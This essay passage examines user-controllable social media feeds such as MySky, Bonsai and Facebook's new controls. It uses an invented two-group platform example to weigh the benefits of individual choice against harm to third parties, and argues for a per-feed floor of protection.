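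MySky, which Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta developed after Stray's ranking trial, is one of the more ambitious of these feeds. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes its settings panel, which follows the three stages of an ordinary recommender system. Users first set what share of the feed comes from each of four sources, for example 30% from people they follow, 20% from posts those people liked, 25% from authors and topics they have liked before, and 25% from posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. Users then set how much the ranking favours engaging posts, constructive posts and politics. Finally, they can apply penalties that stop one author or topic from filling the feed.

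*Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that the constructiveness score builds on Jigsaw's classifiers. Like the formula that slightly reduced polarisation in Stray's trial, the score rewards qualities such as compassion and reasoning and penalises moral outrage and toxicity. But the trial assigned people at random, whereas MySky's users choose their own settings. Those who turn constructiveness up may have been the least hostile to begin with, so the trial's result may not apply to them.

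Bonsai, a system built at Princeton by El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), lets users describe the feed they want in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules. The software fetches posts from those sources, scores them against the rules, and ranks them by the user's preferred balance of relevance, recency and popularity. The user can edit each stage. Fifteen Bluesky users tried it over several weeks. They found new material and filtered out posts they considered irrelevant or toxic, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled with it.

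Facebook brought plain-language controls to a far larger audience on 13 October 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that users can add or remove topics, or type what they want to see into a chatbot prompt. When they mark a post "interested" or "not interested", Facebook may ask why. The controls cover the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. The company promises that recommendations will respond immediately.

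But Facebook may not fully follow a user's request. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that Meta combines the user's instructions with the signals it already collects. Suppose a woman in group B asks for fewer posts about attacks on her community, then reads one carefully because the attack happened on her street. If the software treats her request as just one signal among many, the time she spent reading may count against it. Trattner thinks an explicit pause on a topic should last for its full stated period unless the user changes it. On Threads, another Meta network, requests expire after three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

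### How many people want controls

Stray (2026) announced in *GreenEarth is now MySky* that MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by late August. In *Bluesky lost half its active users*, Lagidze (2026) cites an estimate that 10.7 million people a month used Bluesky's app between April and June. MySky's daily users were equal to about 0.6% of the app's monthly users. Comparing a daily count with a monthly one understates MySky's share, but the share is small even on a network that attracts people who want control of their feeds.

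YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users, 44% prefer the algorithm and 38% prefer chronological order. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it, though people who like the algorithm may simply spend more time on social media. A preference for chronological order doesn't prove that someone wants to manage a panel of sliders.

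El Malki and colleagues cite experiments that Meta ran in 2020, in which more chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. People may have found those feeds worse, or engagement ranking may have been keeping them online longer than they wanted. Time spent doesn't show which explanation is right, which is a good reason to ask people what they want.

### The case for letting people choose

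When three groups voted on a limit on religious insults, a majority preferred another option to whichever one the platform adopted. That problem disappears if each group can have its first choice. A permanent minority doesn't have to persuade the majority, and nobody has to decide whether free expression matters more than respect.

Choice also makes mistakes easier to correct. A user who dislikes a new setting can change it back the same evening, whereas the European Commission may take years to finish a case about a recommender system. Schwartz found that people's values can change with events in their lives, and users can adjust their sliders when that happens.

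Platforms that apply one central rule can also misjudge the people it is supposed to protect. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites research in which platforms treated posts as hate speech when members of minorities were describing racist abuse they had received. Such groups need not wait for a company to understand them if they can run their own feeds, an option Facebook never offered the Rohingya. Black users of Bluesky, led by the programmer Rudy Fraser, have built Blacksky, a set of feeds and moderation tools for their own community.

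This argument is strong for choices that mainly affect the person making them. If someone wants more tradition and less novelty, other people have little reason to object. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may interfere with a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. A user who fills a feed with contempt for another group may cause that kind of harm.

### Harm to people who didn't choose

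Members of group B can remove every hostile post from their own feeds, but they can't change what their neighbours read. The same problem limits group autonomy in divided societies.

Suppose the invented platform has 1,000 users, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. At first, everyone has the same feed, which is capped at two posts a day that are hostile to group B. The platform then removes the cap and lets each user choose. All of group B and 500 members of group A ask for no hostile posts. The other 300 members of group A enjoy them and ask for ten a day. Assume group B suffers one attack for every 6,000 views of hostile posts by members of group A.

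| | Common feed | Chosen feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts a day for each member of group B | 2 | 0 |
| Hostile posts a day for each of 500 members of group A | 2 | 0 |
| Hostile posts a day for each of the other 300 | 2 | 10 |
| Total views by group A in a day | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| Attacks on group B in a 30-day month | 8 | 15 |

Every user now has the feed they asked for, and both groups would report higher satisfaction in a survey. Yet attacks on group B have almost doubled. Its members may also be less prepared, because they filtered out threats that might have warned them.

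The result depends on which feed user choice replaces. If the common feed had ranked by engagement and shown everyone five hostile posts a day, there would have been 20 attacks a month, and choice would have reduced them to 15. The example also assumes a much simpler link between viewing and violence than researchers have established. Piccardi and colleagues, for example, measured feelings rather than attacks in their trial on X. The 300 people who want such posts may already be hostile, or may find the same material elsewhere.

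But the objection holds without an exact rate, as long as some users choose feeds that make them more dangerous to others. There would plausibly have been such users in Myanmar, where a Buddhist nationalist could have used sliders to ask for more about defending the nation and less about tolerance, while a Rohingya villager without a phone would have had no such control.

### Defaults and menus

Most people will probably never change the settings. If users of the invented platform did so at the rate suggested by MySky's share of Bluesky, about six of the 1,000 would choose their own feed, and the rest would see the company's default. Trattner accepts that people who never open the controls still need safe defaults, even if the controls improve. A company could also use the controls as an excuse, telling anyone who complained about the feed that they could have changed it.

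People who do open the settings choose from options that someone else wrote. The researchers who built the 19 sliders renamed "interpersonal conformity" as "Respect" and "dominance" as "Power" to make them easier to understand, but a user may weigh "Respect" differently from "conformity". The researchers acknowledge that any fixed list may miss values that matter to a particular culture. MySky's makers define constructiveness, and users set only how much it counts. An activist who believes that moral outrage is sometimes constructive can only turn the whole score down, and then also loses the reward for compassion and reasoning. Instagram's list of topics starts with those its system has inferred from a user's activity, according to Social Media Today.

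Plain language gives users a much wider choice, since they can describe a value that no designer thought of. But a language model still has to interpret the description. If a believer types "no insults to my religion", the model has to decide whether a former believer's account of leaving the faith is an insult. The former believer has no say in the request and may never learn of it. Dobbe and colleagues wanted people like her to be able to challenge a specification, but she wouldn't know which of thousands of private specifications to challenge.

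### Living with different facts

MySky's politics slider lets people who are tired of arguments see fewer of them. On the invented platform, many members of group A might use such a slider and never see the videos of police beating members of group B. Nobody would have hidden the videos, so group B would have no decision to appeal. The two groups might eventually vote on police reform without many members of group A knowing why it was needed.

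In reply to critics who fear that user controls will create echo chambers, the media scholar Jean Burgess argues that a public square owned by a billionaire and full of "shouting bullies" doesn't allow people to take part equally either. This is a good point about group B, whose members may stop speaking if every post draws abuse. Ordinary feeds are already personalised, so users don't have a common set of facts that choice could destroy. But choice could still separate groups further, especially in places like the segregated Bosnian towns where Facebook may have been some people's main contact with other groups.

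A platform could reduce this risk by reserving a few places in each feed for posts from outside the user's settings. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests using bridging to find posts that express values the user has turned down but that people still widely appreciate. But bridging might again leave out the videos of the beatings, and someone other than the user would have to decide what belonged in those places.

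### A common floor with choice above it

The usual compromise is to set a minimum of protection that no user's settings can remove and let people choose the rest. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed something similar for whole communities in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People could found or join communities with almost any rules they liked, but a central authority would stop one community from attacking another.

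In the example, if the floor allowed no feed to show more than three hostile posts a day, the 300 members of group A who wanted ten would get three. Group A's views of hostile posts would fall to 900 a day, and attacks on group B would fall to between four and five a month, fewer than under the common feed. Everyone else would keep the feed they chose. A limit on the average would change nothing, because the average across all 1,000 users is already three, so the floor has to apply to each feed, even those of people who object to it.

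A platform could set a minimum for a value without an authority to decide it by deriving the minimum from all users' choices. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests that users might be able to change how much of a value they see only within certain percentiles of the whole population. If the bound were the fifth percentile, nobody could reduce tolerance in their feed below the level that 95% of users exceeded. This would restrain a small fringe but fail when hostility was common. If a tenth of users had removed nearly all tolerant posts, the fifth percentile would be close to zero and the bound would permit their settings. In Myanmar in 2017, the bound would have shifted with the majority's choices.

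When Bluesky prepared to let users create their own moderation filters in 2024, the company still set baseline standards for everyone. Its chief executive, Jay Graber, told Fortune (2024) that these would be roughly like those of Twitter before Elon Musk bought it. Bluesky then had nearly five million users and no more than about 20 people working on support and moderation. Baseline standards protect people only in languages that somebody at the company can read, and Fortune could not get a clear answer about how many of these staff could handle languages other than English.

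A legislature would have a better claim to set the floor, and many people would welcome that. *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports that a bipartisan majority supports more government rules, including age checks to keep younger children off social media. But people who agree on protecting children may still disagree about how much contempt for a minority a feed may show. EU law already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but that gives each user another option without limiting what a hostile neighbour may choose. A government at war could also abuse a floor, just as it could abuse a ban on incitement.

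The floor therefore brings back, on a smaller scale, the questions that individual choice was supposed to avoid. Groups A and B would no longer have to agree on how much tradition, humour or politics belongs in a feed, only on what nobody may choose. This helps, because people who disagree about jokes may still agree about threats. But in a vote on the floor, group B would be outnumbered four to one, and its members who don't use the platform couldn't vote. Group B would have some protection from other people's settings if it could demand a review of the floor whenever attacks on its members rose, whether or not those members had accounts. The platform would then have to count offline attacks, which none of these tools does.
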